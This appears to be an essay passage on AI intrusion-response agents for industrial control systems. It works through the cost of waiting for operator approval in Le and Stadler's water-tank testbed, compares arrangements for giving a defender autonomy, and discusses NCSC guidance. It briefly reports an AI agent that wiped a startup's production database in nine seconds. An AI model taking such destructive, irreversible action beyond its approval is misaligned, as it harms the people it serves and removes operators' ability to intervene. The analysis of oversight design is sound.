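*Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026) gives enough detail to calculate the harm that waiting for an operator could cause. Operational technology (OT) is the equipment that monitors and controls industrial processes. Le and Stadler built a replica of a plant in which three supervisory machines control two water tanks, and used PPO to train defenders for it. Every 30 seconds, the defender receives six packet counts and can then do nothing, reset one machine, reset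 one tank's process or reset everything. A reset reboots the target, renews its passwords and changes its network address, and it can briefly interrupt the plant.

The attacker must find the machines, scan one, exploit it, inspect it to learn how it controls the tanks, and then tamper with a tank. Each move takes one period, so the fastest attack lasts two and a half minutes. After a successful exploit, the attacker needs only one more period before it can start tampering.

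In every period, the defender receives a penalty of 1.5 for each exploited machine, 3.5 for each inspected machine and 10 for each corrupted tank. The penalty for resetting is 2 per machine and 3 per tank, so resetting all three machines and both tanks adds 12.

Suppose the attacker has just exploited one machine and is heading straight for a tank. If the defender resets the machine at once, the total is 1.5 + 2 = 3.5. If it waits one period for approval, the attacker inspects the machine and is ready to tamper. In Le and Stadler's equations, resetting the machine doesn't block tampering in the same period, so by then the response with the lowest total is to reset everything.

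| Delay for approval | Cheapest response | Total cost if the attack is real |
|---|---|---|
| None | Reset the machine | 3.5 |
| 30 seconds | Reset everything | 17 |
| 60 seconds | Reset everything, with one tank already corrupted | 30.5 |

The alert might also be false. Let $p$ be the probability that the attacker really has exploited the machine. Resetting it at once costs $2 + 1.5p$ on average. Waiting 30 seconds for an operator who is always right costs $17p$, because the operator refuses every false alarm. Acting at once is therefore cheaper when

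$$2 + 1.5p < 17p, \qquad \text{that is, when } p > 0.13.$$

With these costs, the defender should reset the machine immediately if the chance that the attack is real is at least 14%. If the attacker would spend the next period exploring instead of tampering, resetting the single machine after 30 seconds would still work, so waiting would cost $7p$ and the threshold would rise to 36%.

Le and Stadler chose these costs, and a real plant might set a much higher cost for rebooting a machine that controls a running process. They leave operational safety for future work, and they didn't test the defender with operators.

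A 30-second limit may be too short for an operator to decide. Rajhans's participants took 17 to 21 seconds per alert, and SENTINEL-RL takes about 6 seconds to prepare its recommendation, which leaves only 3 to 7 seconds for the operator to notice the request. The participants were also classifying alerts in a quiet test, and deciding whether to interrupt a plant may take longer.

The best of Le and Stadler's defenders keeps 500 guesses about the state of the plant and turns them into probabilities, such as an 80% chance that the attacker has exploited a particular machine. Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, suggests that a console could display such a probability. An operator could understand it at a glance, and it would accurately reflect what the policy receives as input. But it would not explain why the policy chose to reset that machine.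 Pogorelec also points out that the guesses depend on a model of how the attacker behaves. An unfamiliar attacker could make the probabilities wrong, and Nguyen and colleagues' result suggests that displaying them would then do harm.

Le and Stadler also tested a rule that an operator could check by hand. It multiplies the probability of each stage of the attack by that stage's cost, adds up the results and resets the machine if the total passes a threshold. The trained defender did consistently better in simulation. The rule's weakness may be that it counts only current costs. If the threshold equals the reset cost of 2, the rule doesn't reset a machine that the attacker has certainly exploited, because that stage costs only 1.5. It resets the machine only once there is more than a 25% chance that the attacker has also inspected it. Tampering may be under way by then, so the operator would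 get a clear explanation of a reset that might have come too late.

### Approve, review or act alone

The purpose of an explanation depends on how much autonomy the organisation gives the defender. The organisation can require approval before an action, let the defender act and notify the operator afterwards, or let it act alone but only take steps from a list of reversible ones.

| Arrangement | If the attack is real | If the alarm is false | Purpose of the explanation |
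|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | The attack continues while the operator reads | A refusal prevents any disruption | To help the operator approve or refuse within seconds |
| Notice after action | The defender responds at once | Disruption lasts until the operator reverses the action | To help the operator decide whether to reverse it |
| Automatic action limited to reversible steps | The defender responds at once, but its permitted steps may be too weak | Disruption is limited and easy to end | To help engineers review the limits later |

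Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) treats how freely an agent may act as the first choice to make. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, summarises its interim guidance from August 2026, which covers agents that only make suggestions, agents that need approval for each step and agents that act alone. The more freely an agent acts, the stronger the controls must be. These controls include oversight, tight limits on access and running the agent in a restricted environment, according to Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

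Human operators are still usually expected to approve serious steps before a system takes them. Kim Hammar, who worked on the language-model defender described by Gao and colleagues, told Help Net Security that fully autonomous response is unrealistic in the next few years because networks, attacks and regulations differ so much (*Using lightweight LLMs to cut incident response times and reduce hallucinations*). Hammar expects operators to spend more of their time guiding and validating such systems. The delay from waiting for approval may become harder to accept as attackers also use agents, the subject of NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*.

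Telling the operator after the agent acts avoids the delay, but it works only if someone can undo the damage. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* describes an AI agent that wiped the production database of the startup PocketOS in nine seconds. No operator would have read an explanation in that time, and reading one afterwards would not restore the data. The article also reports that the security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States advise organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

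Limiting the defender to reversible steps can leave it with too few options. In Le and Stadler's plant, nobody can undo an interruption caused by a reset, so a strict limit would permit only monitoring. A temporary block would be a compromise. In the earlier example, the defender could block the file server's connection to the payroll database for two minutes while it asks the operator to approve full isolation. The organisation would have to decide in advance what happens if nobody answers. If the block expires, the attacker can carry on, and if it stays, the defender has in effect acted without approval.

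### Proving that an action is safe

In September 2026, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, gave advice on which defensive actions to automate in *One does not simply defend agentically*. He starts from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive ones are political. An attacker needs an exploit that works, while a defender also needs the organisation to accept the risk of breaking something. Chismon therefore expects defensive agents to struggle to keep up with attackers' agents unless organisations approach the problem differently.

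ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* describes a proposal to estimate how risky each defensive action is and automate the least risky ones, which are often tasks that advise a human instead of changing a system directly. Chismon also calls for research into how to prove deterministically that supposedly low-risk actions really are. One example is using AI to analyse traffic logs and show conclusively that the organisation knows every route by which clients connect. Another is finding out whether AI can take a system's programs apart and show exactly which network calls they could ever make.

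For some actions, a proof that the action cannot disrupt legitimate work could replace an explanation. If analysis showed that no legitimate program on the file server ever needs to contact the payroll database, blocking that connection could not interrupt anyone's work, whatever the policy's reason for blocking it. But if the nightly backup uses the connection, the proof fails and a human needs to judge whether to block it.

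Logs alone would be a weak basis for proving that an action is safe. A month of traffic could miss a connection that the payroll software makes only at the end of the tax year. Analyzing the programs themselves could reveal that connection, but the next software update might add another. Proving that the action is safe also doesn't establish that it will stop the attack, since the attacker may have another route to the database.

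In ITPro's account, actions are ranked by risk, and an action can be automated without an explanation of the agent's decision. Explanations matter more for actions that are too risky to automate, because an operator has to decide whether to approve each action.

Explanations also matter for low-risk advisory tasks. An agent that only gives advice can't disconnect a server, but an operator who trusts bad advice can still disconnect one. In the made-up figures at the start of this section, explanations raised the number of wrong actions the operator approved from 10 to 16 per 100 recommendations. Before an organisation classes such an agent as low-risk, it should give its own staff some recommendations it knows are wrong and count how many they accept.
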